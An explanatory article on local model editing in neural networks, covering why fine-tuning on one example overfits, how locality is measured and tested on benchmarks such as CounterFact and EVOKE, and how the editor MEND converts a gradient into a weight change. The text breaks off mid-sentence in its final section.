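# Local model editing: correcting one prediction of a neural network, and why editors such as MEND rarely change the mechanism behind many

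## The problem of correcting a single prediction

Model editing means changing a trained neural network's answer to one input, and to close variants such as paraphrases, without retraining the whole network or changing its other answers. Engineers want to do this because networks make mistakes and answers that were correct at training time can go out of date. Most of the research concerns language models and the facts they reproduce, though the first experiments, in 2020, corrected image classifiers and translation systems.

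### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. BERT-base, a small language model by today's standards, has 110 million. The network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The network then outputs a probability for each possible answer or, if it writes text, for each possible next word or piece of a word.

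Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad an output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.01 about 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient: θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the set of all weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α sets the size of the step. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, usually with far fewer examples. The crudest way to edit a model is to fine-tune it on a single example.

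Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which carries information between positions in the text, and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron", or feed-forward) layer, which processes each position separately. An MLP layer has two main weight matrices. The first compares the incoming list of numbers with thousands of stored patterns, and a non-linear function then shrinks the weak matches to zero or near it. The second holds an output for each pattern, and the layer adds up these outputs, weighting each by how well its pattern matched. This is why *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the patterns and outputs as keys and values, and why many editors change MLP weights.

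A fact does not have one fixed location, however. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately at 160 locations, covering attention and MLP weights in all 32 layers, and repeated the experiment on two other models. Tuning almost any of the locations could teach the model the new answers. The locations differed much more in how well the new answers carried over to paraphrases and in how much damage the tuning did elsewhere.

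### The prime minister example

The field's standard example comes from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editor MEND. A language model trained in 2019 might well answer "Theresa May" to the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", but by the time of the paper the right answer was Boris Johnson. A good edit would correct the answer to this question and to variants such as "Who is the UK PM?" without changing the answer to "What team does Messi play for?" Mitchell and colleagues made this edit to T5-small, a small question-answering model. The model answered "Theresa May" to both wordings before the edit and "Boris Johnson" to both afterwards, although MEND had received only the longer one.

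The correction is now out of date too. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to the British government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026). He is the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade, according to AsiaOne's *Burnham becomes UK's 7th prime minister in decade after Starmer resigns* (2026), so a model would have needed this same correction several times over that period.

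The *edit pair* is the input to be corrected and the new output wanted for it, here the question and "Boris Johnson". The *equivalence neighbourhood* is the set of inputs, such as paraphrases, whose answers should change along with the edited one. An edit has *reliability* if the edited model gives the new answer to the edited input, and *generality* if the model gives it across the equivalence neighbourhood. An edit has *locality in input space* if it leaves the model's outputs unchanged on inputs outside that neighbourhood. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, note that other authors write "efficacy" for reliability, "paraphrase" for generality and "specificity" for locality.

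Two scores summarise the result of an edit. *Edit success* is the edited model's average accuracy on the edited input and its equivalence neighbourhood. *Drawdown* is the loss of performance on other inputs. Mazzia and colleagues define it as 1 minus the ratio of the edited model's accuracy to the original model's accuracy on a test set, so a model that falls from 80% to 76% has a drawdown of 0.05. The exact definition varies between papers. Mitchell and colleagues use the drop in accuracy or, for models that generate text, the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word.

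An editor can fail on either score while doing perfectly on the other. Mitchell (2022) shows this in a Stanford lecture, *Editing the Behaviors of Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, with a three-question test made up of the two wordings about the prime minister and the question about Messi. If both wordings yield "Boris Johnson" and Messi's team stays the same, edit success is 1 and drawdown is 0. If only one wording changes, edit success falls to 0.5 and drawdown is still 0. If the model answers "Boris Johnson" to all three questions, edit success and drawdown are both 1.

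### Where the problem came from

Mazzia and colleagues credit Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, with first posing the problem. They were concerned with single errors that have serious consequences, such as a misread image in a self-driving car. They explain that in most networks the prediction for one input depends on all the weights, so changing the weights to correct that prediction can spoil others. Engineers could either add the correction to the training data and retrain from scratch, which took a lot of computation, or put a lookup table in front of the model to override its answer on the problem input. A lookup table needs little computation and is perfectly local, but it fails when someone rephrases the question or photographs the object from another angle, so in the terms above it has reliability without generality.

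Sinitsin and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They took a classifier with a test error of 6.3% and made 1,000 edits, each forcing a randomly chosen label onto one image. With plain gradient descent, a single edit shifted the test error by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better optimiser, confined to one group of layers, reduced the average shift to 1.77 points.

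Editable Training changes how the network is initially trained. At each training step, it makes a trial edit and adds a penalty if the edit does not succeed within a few gradient steps or if it changes the outputs on other inputs. This cut the average shift to 0.86 points and barely changed the ordinary test error. But it made training about 2.5 times slower, and it must be done before anyone finds a mistake, which is a serious drawback for a large language model that somebody else has already trained.

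### Why fine-tuning on one example fails

Suppose the model is already trained and the engineer has only one edit pair. Many different weight changes would lower the loss on that pair by making "Boris Johnson" more probable after that exact question. Some would make "Boris Johnson" more probable after any question, while others would affect only the exact wording. The loss can't be used to distinguish these from the change the engineer intended, because the training set contains no paraphrases or unrelated questions. In ordinary training, other examples provide this evidence. Without them, the model overfits, which means it fits its one example but gets paraphrases or unrelated questions wrong.

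De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, measured both kinds of error. They edited a BERT model that judges claims true or false and a BART model that answers questions. They fine-tuned each model on a single example until the answer changed, for up to 100 gradient steps, adjusting every layer in some runs and only the first in others. They also trained an editor, KnowledgeEditor, under two restrictions. All figures are percentages, and the paraphrases are machine-generated.

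| Method | Claims: new answer given | Claims: paraphrases changed | Claims: other answers kept | Questions: new answer given | Questions: paraphrases changed | Questions: other answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 100.0 | 42.2 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 95.6 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned editor, limit on weight change | 99.1 | 99.0 | 45.1 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 46.7 |
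| Learned editor, limit on output change | 98.8 | 82.7 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 86.5 | 98.7 |

Fine-tuning the first layer of the claim-checking model produced a correction that applied to only 42% of paraphrases of the edited claim. Fine-tuning all the layers extended the correction to nearly all paraphrases, but in the question-answering model it also changed about a third of the answers that should have stayed the same.

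Giving the procedure some of the missing evidence helps only in part. Mitchell and colleagues tried a version of fine-tuning that also used the original training data and penalized changes to the model's outputs on it. On GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, the penalty cut the rise in perplexity from 0.195 to 0.026, but it also lowered edit success from an already low 0.55 to 0.40. The extra data showed which outputs the edit should leave unchanged, but not which rewordings it should cover.

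Research outside model editing has also found spillover from single facts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) reports experiments with 1,320 short texts, in which training on a new fact could lead a model to mention it in unrelated contexts. The probability of a text's key words before training predicted the extent of this spillover.

Keeping the new weights close to the old ones does not guarantee that the network will behave much as it did before. Earlier work had limited the distance between weights for this purpose, but De Cao and colleagues objected that this distance is a poor guide to the distance between outputs. Arithmetic supports their objection. The change in an output is approximately a sum over all the weights, where each term is the change in a weight times the output's sensitivity to that weight. With 110 million terms, the total can be large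 even if every change is minute, provided that the changes push the output in the same direction. A limit on distance also treats all weights alike, although some affect the output much more than others. In generated text, a slight shift in probabilities can alter one word and with it everything that follows.

The two lower rows of the table show a direct test of this point. De Cao and colleagues trained the same editor once with a limit on how far the weights could move and once with a limit on how much the output probabilities for other inputs could change. Fewer than half of the other answers were preserved with the limit on weights, compared with about 98% with the limit on outputs. A limit on weights preserved far more, 94 to 96%, when they applied it to ordinary fine-tuning of all layers. However, about a fifth of the edits to the question-answering model then failed to produce the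 intended answer.

Yang and colleagues recently argued that fine-tuning has compared poorly with other methods because it was run badly. Most published comparisons fine-tuned a model on one correction until the model produced it, then moved on to the next, and later corrections overwrote earlier ones. When Yang and colleagues instead made repeated passes over all 1,000 corrections, LLaMA-3-8B reproduced 99.7% of them, up from 75.3%, and 91.8% of paraphrases, up from 67.2%. Fine-tuning therefore works better for large sets of corrections than the earlier comparisons suggested. With a single correction, however, the two procedures are the same, so this result does not solve the problem of the missing evidence.

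### Editors built for the purpose

Other edits can supply the missing evidence about how a correction should spread. KnowledgeEditor is a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs another network's weights or a change to them. It takes in a question, the model's present answer and the wanted one, and returns a weight change. De Cao and colleagues trained it on a large collection of sample edits, rewarding changes that produced the wanted answer and restricting those that disturbed other outputs. The weight change it returns for a new edit therefore reflects how the earlier edits should have spread. Supplying paraphrases during this training raised the share of paraphrases that changed with an edit from 83% to 95% on the claim-checking model. MEND is also a hypernetwork, and it reshapes the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would have used.

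Yao and colleagues and Yang and colleagues classify the available editors somewhat differently, but three families account for most of them:

- Learned editors, such as KnowledgeEditor and MEND, are hypernetworks that convert an edit pair into a weight change after training on many sample edits.
- Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, identify the weights most responsible for a fact and calculate a change to those weights directly.
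- External memories, such as SERAC, leave the original weights alone and store corrections beside the model, to be retrieved when a related input arrives.

All three were developed for the same goal, which is to change the answer in one small neighbourhood of inputs and nowhere else. But many faults in a trained model cause errors on unrelated inputs for one shared reason. An image classifier that relies on the background instead of the object will get thousands of unrelated pictures wrong, and correcting one of them may leave that reliance in place. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana et al., 2022) uses the prime minister example to describe earlier model editing as "local" in input space, and contrasts it with the paper's own aim of altering which features a model relies on. This leaves open whether a tool built to change one answer can change the reason behind many.

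## What locality in input space means and how it is tested

Real edits rarely reach the ideal of leaving every output outside the equivalence neighbourhood unchanged, so researchers need a number for how far short they fall. Mitchell and colleagues define it as an average over unrelated inputs:

E[ KL( p_old(· | x) ‖ p_new(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a *locality example*, an input drawn at random and therefore very unlikely to be related to the edit. The terms p_old(· | x) and p_new(· | x) are the probabilities that the original and edited models, respectively, give to the possible outputs for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and E is the average over all the inputs drawn. A smaller average means a more local edit.

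The divergence for one input is a sum over the possible answers, in which each answer contributes its old probability times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its old probability to its new one. Suppose that before an edit, a claim-checking model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" 0.1 for an unrelated claim. If the edit changes neither probability, each ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. If the edited model gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23, but accuracy stays the same because the model still answers "true". If it gives 0.4 and 0.6, the answer changes to "false" and the divergence rises to 0.55.

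For a true-or-false claim, this sum has only two terms. For a question with a free-text answer, it would need one for every possible string of words, so Mitchell and colleagues approximate it. They feed both models the answer recorded in the dataset, such as "EastEnders" for a question about a soap-opera character, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step they compute the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token, then average over the steps.

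The formula is weaker than the ideal of no change anywhere. It requires only that the average change be small, and that average depends on which dataset the experimenter draws from. Mitchell and colleagues use the divergence mainly to train MEND, and they report drawdown as the measure of how local its edits are.

### Three meanings of "local"

Researchers call an edit "local" in three senses. An edit is local in input space if it changes the output for few inputs, and local in weight space if it changes few weights or changes all of them only slightly. An edit may also be called local because it stays within one internal component, such as a single MLP layer. None of these properties guarantees another, as four simple changes to a transformer show.

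| Change to the network | Outputs | Weights | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the fixed number that the output layer adds to the score of "Rome" | Shift for every input | One changes | One |
| Reorder the stored patterns in every MLP layer, moving each pattern's output with it | Stay the same | Almost all MLP weights change | Every MLP layer |
| Reorder the stored patterns in a single MLP layer in the same way | Stay the same | Millions change | One |
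| Nudge one weight in every layer | Can shift for any input | A few change slightly | Every layer |

Reordering the patterns in an MLP layer does not change the outputs, because the layer adds up the patterns' outputs and the order of a sum doesn't matter. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out more generally that very different weights can produce exactly the same function.

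Real editors show the same gaps. De Cao and colleagues' editor changed many other answers despite a limit on how far the weights could move. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ROME, an editor that changes a single MLP layer. After ROME was used to make GPT-2-medium place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre.

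Lubana and colleagues draw their contrast only in input space, so evidence that an editor changes a single layer does not directly support or contradict it.

### Where the equivalence neighbourhood ends

An edit to a model's answer about Mexico's president should not change its answer about the vice president, because the two questions concern different offices even though they differ by only one word. Mitchell and colleagues report that MEND failed this test on T5-small. They changed the model's answer for the president from Enrique Peña Nieto to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and the model then named López Obrador as vice president too. Before the edit it had answered "Yadier Benjamin Ramos". Mexico has had no vice president since 1917, so both answers were wrong and a test of accuracy would record no damage. The divergence would record it because it compares the edited model with the original.

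Other cases are harder to classify. Once a model has been edited to say that Boris Johnson is prime minister, its answer to "Is Boris Johnson a private citizen?" should change as well, even though this question does not paraphrase the edited one. If it were among the locality examples, the formula would count the correct change as damage. Mitchell and colleagues raise this example and note that their equivalence neighbourhoods do not cover it. In practice, whoever builds the dataset decides where the neighbourhood ends. In Mitchell and colleagues' question-answering tests, it consists of rewordings that a program made by translating each question into another language and back. For running text, it consists of the same passage with some of its opening words cut off.

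Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that no simple rule could determine how a model's other beliefs should change after an edit. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from a third country, and nothing in the edit determines how probable "Obama is American" should now be. Ordinary edits raise the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, he might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer one. Other edits should change how probable a related fact is, by an amount that is hard to specify. On learning that an animal is a vertebrate, one should revise the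 probability that it is venomous, but annotators would struggle to say by how much.

The implications of a fact also depend on what else one believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle about whether all ravens are black. Suppose every raven seen so far is black. If only one object in the world remains unseen, learning that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black, but if billions remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence. Two models with different background beliefs could therefore respond differently to the same edit and both be right. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on editing that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

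Their own solution is to generate sentences from facts in the database Wikidata, train a small language model on them and fit a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that every related statement should have after an edit. This makes the boundary precise, but only for a simplified, artificial world and a model trained from scratch.

Many cases are clear despite these objections. If an engineer corrects a model's answer about who makes the Opel Astra, its answer about who makes the Volkswagen Golf should stay the same. A locality test can use only questions like this, provided that it includes enough of them.

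### How random questions hide damage

Most early tests included very few questions close to the edit. Suppose 3 of a test's 1,000 questions are close to the edit, and the edit makes the model answer all 3 incorrectly. Accuracy falls by 0.003, which looks like almost perfect locality, although the model now fails every question on which an error was likely. A smaller test may miss the problem. If 3 in every 1,000 possible questions are close to the edit, a random sample of 100 will contain none of them about 74% of the time.

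MEND's published results fit this pattern. On T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion weights, its edit success was 0.89 and its drawdown was below 0.001. But in individual edits to the smaller T5-large, Mitchell and colleagues found errors on inputs close to the edited one. After they corrected the maker of the Astra from Mahindra to Opel, the model still answered correctly for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it also gave Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Golf. After they corrected the artist who recorded *Thriller* to Michael Jackson, the model also credited him with AC/DC's *Back in Black*. Mitchell and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

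Drawdown can also hide damage because it is a net figure. An edit that breaks ten answers and repairs ten others leaves accuracy unchanged. Mitchell and colleagues suspect something similar in their T5 models, which may not have finished learning to answer questions in the required form. Any edit would then also train the model slightly on the task, which could offset some of the harm.

They concede that their locality examples were too easy to stop the model from "changing its output for distinct but related inputs", and suggest using harder ones. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, tried a similar approach with ROME, MEMIT and two similar editors. One of their edits changes the maker of the iPad from Apple to Honda, after which the model should still identify the iPhone 11 as an Apple product. They required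 the editor to preserve one such neighbouring fact when computing the edit. This modestly reduced errors on other neighbouring facts, by up to 6 percentage points.

### Tests with questions close to the edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, replaced random questions with questions about neighbouring subjects. Its dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements for editors to insert, each with test prompts about other subjects that share the old answer. If the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, one prompt asks for the native language of Montesquieu. The edited model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts the model passes.

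Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues made this test harder by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". They called the new version CounterFact+ and ran it on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

| Model | Score on CounterFact | Score on CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
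| After constrained fine-tuning of one layer | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| After ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| After MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

MEMIT seemed to do almost no harm on CounterFact, but both MEMIT and ROME did worse than simple fine-tuning on CounterFact+. ROME's score fell by 46 points and MEMIT's by 42. The sentence added in CounterFact+ explains some of this, since it also lowered the unedited model's score by 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat text from their prompt, but more than half of each drop came from the edit.

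CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts always change the subject and keep the relation, so they also can't reveal when an edit makes the model give the new answer to every question about the same subject. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) illustrates this error with the Olympic Games. After an edit changed the next host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model gave Los Angeles as the previous host city too.

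The benchmark KnowEdit has the opposite gap, because fewer than 1% of the locality prompts change the subject in the three of its datasets that *Precise Localization of Memories* uses. On two sets of these prompts, GPT-J kept its original answer in only 37% and 33% of cases after a ROME edit, and in 53% and 41% after a MEMIT edit. The same model and editors scored about 0.8 on CounterFact. The scores are not strictly comparable, because KnowEdit requires the model's top answer to stay the same, while CounterFact only requires the old answer to outrank the new one. Even so, the difference is large enough to show how much a locality score depends on which neighbours the test includes.

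In October 2026, Ye and colleagues tested both directions on more recent models with EVOKE, a benchmark of false facts with prompts designed to provoke errors. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, one prompt is about when Microsoft was founded, which keeps the subject and changes the relation, and another is about who founded Amazon, which keeps the relation and changes the subject. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model gave the inserted answer a higher probability than the correct one, so lower is better.

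| Editor | Llama-3.1-8B: same subject | Llama-3.1-8B: same relation | Mistral-7B: same subject | Mistral-7B: same relation | Qwen3.5-9B: same subject | Qwen3.5-9B: same relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| MEMIT | 72.9 | 18.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 75.3 | 18.6 |
| ROME | 57.4 | 15.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 67.3 | 18.4 |
| MEND | 26.0 | 60.1 | 24.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 84.4 |
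| Fine-tuning | 88.2 | 92.2 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 91.7 | 93.1 |

After a MEMIT edit, the models favoured the new answer for 70 to 75% of other questions about the same subject, but for only 18 to 21% of questions with the same relation and a different subject. The unedited models already made the second error 10 to 16% of the time, so much of the lower figure predates the edit. Ye and colleagues call the problem subject overfitting. They argue that the edit is ambiguous because MEMIT works on the network's internal representation of the subject. The network may learn "Microsoft's founder is Steve Jobs", as intended, or the cruder rule "when Microsoft comes up, answer Steve Jobs".

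MEND mostly made the opposite error. It gave the new answer for other subjects with the same relation in 50 to 84% of cases, just as it had named Opel as the manufacturer of the Golf. MEMIT would therefore score better than MEND on a benchmark like CounterFact and worse on one like KnowEdit.

These percentages don't estimate everyday error rates, because EVOKE's prompts target weak spots. They also come from comparing only two answers, so a model that fails a prompt might give a third answer when it replies. They are compatible with MEND's tiny drawdown, since questions this close to an edit are rare in a random sample.

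### Scores that miss the change

Even with well-chosen questions, poor scoring can hide the effects of an edit. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three faults in the usual scores. The scores compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset instead of the model's answer before the edit. They reward fluent wording unrelated to the question. They also sort answers into right and wrong, although an output can shift by any amount.

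Liu and colleagues showed that reference answers poorly represent a model's behaviour before editing. They put 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE, a widely used question-answering dataset, to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model judge whether its replies agreed with the reference answers. Only 33% did. Of those, just 0.5% matched word for word, because a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". A test that requires an exact match would therefore count nearly every answer as damaged even without an edit.

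A common, more lenient alternative supplies the reference answer up to each token in turn and checks whether the model predicts the next one. After "Massachusetts", a model may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The score therefore barely distinguishes facts the model can recall from those it can't. Llama got 40.6% of the tokens right on questions where its own reply agreed with the reference, and 37.6% where its reply disagreed.

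To test how sensitive the scores are, Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits at once to the same model. MEMIT has a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge, and they varied it by a factor of 10,000. The table shows the results on ZsRE.

| Strength of protection | Reference tokens predicted (%) | KL divergence from unedited model | Most probable next token unchanged (%) |
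|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4 | 0.046 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 42.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 43.4 | 0.659 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 43.1 | 0.761 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 42.9 | 1.032 | 29.4 |

As protection weakened, the model's behaviour moved further from the original, until the most probable next token was the same for only 29% of questions. The usual score varied by no more than four points, and every edited model scored higher than the unedited one. On a version of CounterFact, the share of questions with an unchanged top token fell from 95.4% to 74.1%, while the usual score, which only measures whether the old answer outranks the new one, fell from 89.7% to 87.1%.

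The usual locality scores also rank editors differently from one dataset to the other. Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors on both datasets and compared the two orders with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.98 for success on the edited facts, but 0.28 and −0.09 for the usual locality scores. An editor's locality rank on one dataset therefore did little or nothing to predict its rank on the other.

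To fix this, Liu and colleagues drop the reference answers and compare the model's predictions before and after the edit. One of their measures is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at the end of the question, just before the answer begins. The other is top-k overlap, the percentage of the k most probable next tokens that are the same before and after the edit. If four of the top five tokens are the same, the overlap is 80%. When they ranked the ten editors by how often the most probable token changed, τ between the two datasets rose to 0.97.

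Liu and colleagues do not claim the divergence as their own idea. It is essentially the definition that Mitchell and colleagues gave in 2021, and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had also added it to CounterFact+ after noticing that the Louvre edit made "Vatican" more probable, a side effect that comparing "Paris" with "Rome" could not reveal. Both of the measures Liu and colleagues use cover only the first token of the answer, so they miss later changes. Liu and colleagues also judged the measures partly by how closely they tracked MEMIT's protection setting, which they accept is an imperfect guide to real locality. The results still depend on the choice of questions. If the locality examples are random, an average divergence can hide three broken neighbours among 1,000, just as drawdown does.

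Some researchers have begun to measure locality this way. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports the divergence and the top-k overlap alongside the older scores. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses edits to suppress memorised text, reports the divergence on random passages and also tests harder cases, where the suppressed words are the right continuation in a different context. It also checks the edited model on general benchmarks. *MuEdit* (November 2026) still measures locality as accuracy on answers that should stay the same.

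## How MEND turns one correction into a weight change

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) uses small networks to transform the fine-tuning gradient for one edit pair. Mitchell and colleagues trained these networks on many sample edits. The networks are separate from the trained model they edit, whose weights stay fixed until someone requests an edit. Training the networks takes less than a day on a single graphics processor, even when the model being edited has more than 10 billion weights.

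### Why two lists of numbers describe the whole gradient

A gradient has one entry for every weight, so a network that took in the whole gradient would have to be enormous. MEND avoids this by using a property of the layers it edits. Such a layer multiplies its input u, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W to produce the output z = Wu. Each number in the output is a sum:

z_i = Σ_j W_ij u_j

The weight W_ij appears only in the sum for z_i, where it multiplies u_j. If W_ij rises by a small amount, z_i therefore rises by u_j times that amount and no other output changes. Let δ_i be the rate at which the loss rises as z_i rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, works these rates out from the last layer back to the first. By the chain rule, the gradient for a single weight is the product of the two rates:

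∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i u_j

The gradient for the whole matrix is then δuᵀ, the *outer product* of δ and u. This is the table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of u. If u = (2, 1) and δ = (−2, 2), the gradient has the rows (−4, −2) and (4, 2). Both rows are multiples of u, so the matrix has rank one.

For a layer with d inputs and d outputs, the 2d numbers in u and δ determine all d² entries of the gradient. In some large models d is about 10,000, so 20,000 numbers determine 100 million entries. Mitchell and colleagues calculate that even a simple linear editor that read the full gradient and returned a rank-one change would need 2d³ weights. At d = 10,000 that is 2 trillion weights, about 180 times as many as in the largest model they edited.

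The layer processes each token of a question separately, so its gradient is a sum of outer products, one per token. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rank of this sum can't exceed the number of tokens. In its tests of 100 prompts on GPT-2 and Llama2-7B, the rank equalled the length of the prompt more than 98.5% of the time in every MLP layer but the last. In the last layer the rank was one, because only the final token's prediction enters the loss. MEND transforms each token's pair of vectors separately and adds up the results, so its weight change can have a rank of 10 or even 100.

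Katz and colleagues also worked out how an ordinary gradient step changes an MLP layer. In the first matrix, the step adds copies of the layer's current input to the stored patterns or subtracts copies from them, which changes how strongly a similar input will match next time. In the second, it moves the stored outputs towards the new answer. When they edited a model to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the input copied into the first matrix of one layer corresponded to the word "team", and the second matrix moved towards "Paris". The raw gradient already links a kind of input to a new output, so MEND has to adjust how wide a range of inputs that link covers.

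### The edit, step by step

Once its editor networks are trained, MEND makes an edit in a single pass:

1. Run the model on the edited question and record the input u of every layer to be edited, for each token.
2. Compute the loss, −log p(new answer | question), and backpropagate it to get δ for the same layers and tokens.
3. Feed each pair (u, δ) to the editor network, which returns two new vectors of the same lengths, ũ and δ̃.
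4. Form the outer product of each new pair, add them up and subtract the result from the old weights: W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ.

Mitchell and colleagues call ũ a pseudoactivation and δ̃ a pseudodelta because they replace the layer's real input and real output gradient. MEND learns the step size α, a single number per layer, during training. It runs the procedure once per correction, whereas fine-tuning may need up to 100 steps. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editor MEMIT, reports that MEND took 98 seconds to make 10,000 updates to GPT-J, while ROME took more than 12 hours.

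MEND edits only a few layers near the end of the network. In GPT and BERT models, it edits the six MLP matrices in the last three blocks. T5 and BART models have an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. MEND edits the last two blocks of each, for a total of eight MLP matrices. Mitchell and colleagues also tried editing the attention matrices in the same blocks, but this worked less well on all four large models. On GPT-J, for example, edit success fell from 0.88 to 0.54.

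The editor network itself is small. It joins u and δ into one list, x, and applies two formulas:

h = x + σ(s₁ ⊙ (U₁V₁x + b) + o₁)

g(x) = h + σ(s₂ ⊙ U₂V₂h + o₂)

Here σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. U₁, V₁, U₂ and V₂ are the editor's main weights. Each U is tall and narrow, and each V is short and wide, so the number of weights grows in proportion to d instead of d². The first half of g(x) is ũ and the second half is δ̃.

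Both formulas add a correction to their own input. Mitchell and colleagues set U₁ and U₂ to zero before training, so both corrections start at zero and the editor returns the vectors it received. With this *identity initialisation*, an untrained MEND makes roughly the change that fine-tuning would make, and training only has to improve on it.

The change is only roughly the same because MEND first rescales the vectors. The entries of u and δ can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, which slows the editor's training. *Input normalisation* shifts and scales each entry to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the sample edits.

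MEND also shares the editor weights U, V and b across all matrices of the same shape, so a typical transformer needs two sets, one for the first MLP matrix in each block and one for the second. The scales s and offsets o differ from layer to layer, so the editor can still treat each layer somewhat differently.

### How the editor is trained

Each training example combines an edit pair, a rewording of the edited question and an unrelated question. Mitchell and colleagues, in the slides for their conference talk, use the edit pair "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the rewording "The prime minister of the UK is currently who?" and the unrelated question "What team does Messi play for?" An inner loop runs the editor on the edit pair and produces an edited model. An outer loop then tests the edited model on the other two questions, using two losses:

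L_e = −log p_edited(new answer | rewording)

L_loc = KL( p_old(· | unrelated question) ‖ p_edited(· | unrelated question) )

The first is small if the edited model also gives the new answer to the rewording. The second is the divergence that defines locality, computed on one locality example at a time. The outer loss is their weighted sum, L = c_e L_e + L_loc, with c_e = 0.1 in all experiments. Training backpropagates the outer loss through the edited weights to the editor, and an optimiser adjusts the editor's weights. The model's own weights stay fixed during training, and each new example starts from the unedited model.

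With this value of c_e, side effects count heavily in the outer loss. If the edited model gives the new answer a probability of 0.5 on the rewording, L_e is 0.69 and adds 0.069 to the outer loss. An edit that lowers the probability of "true" for one unrelated claim from 0.9 to 0.75 adds about the same amount. Later users have set the weight differently. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), which still uses MEND as a baseline, sets it to 1.0 and uses three locality examples per edit.

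The new answers in the training data need only be plausible. One sample edit makes Addis Ababa the birthplace of Ursula K. Le Guin, who was born in Berkeley, California. A false birthplace is as useful as a true one because the editor has to learn how any change of birthplace should spread.

### How a rank-one update spreads to other inputs

An edit to one question can affect another because both pass through the same matrix. Suppose another input reaches the edited layer as the vector v. For a single token's update, the layer's new output is

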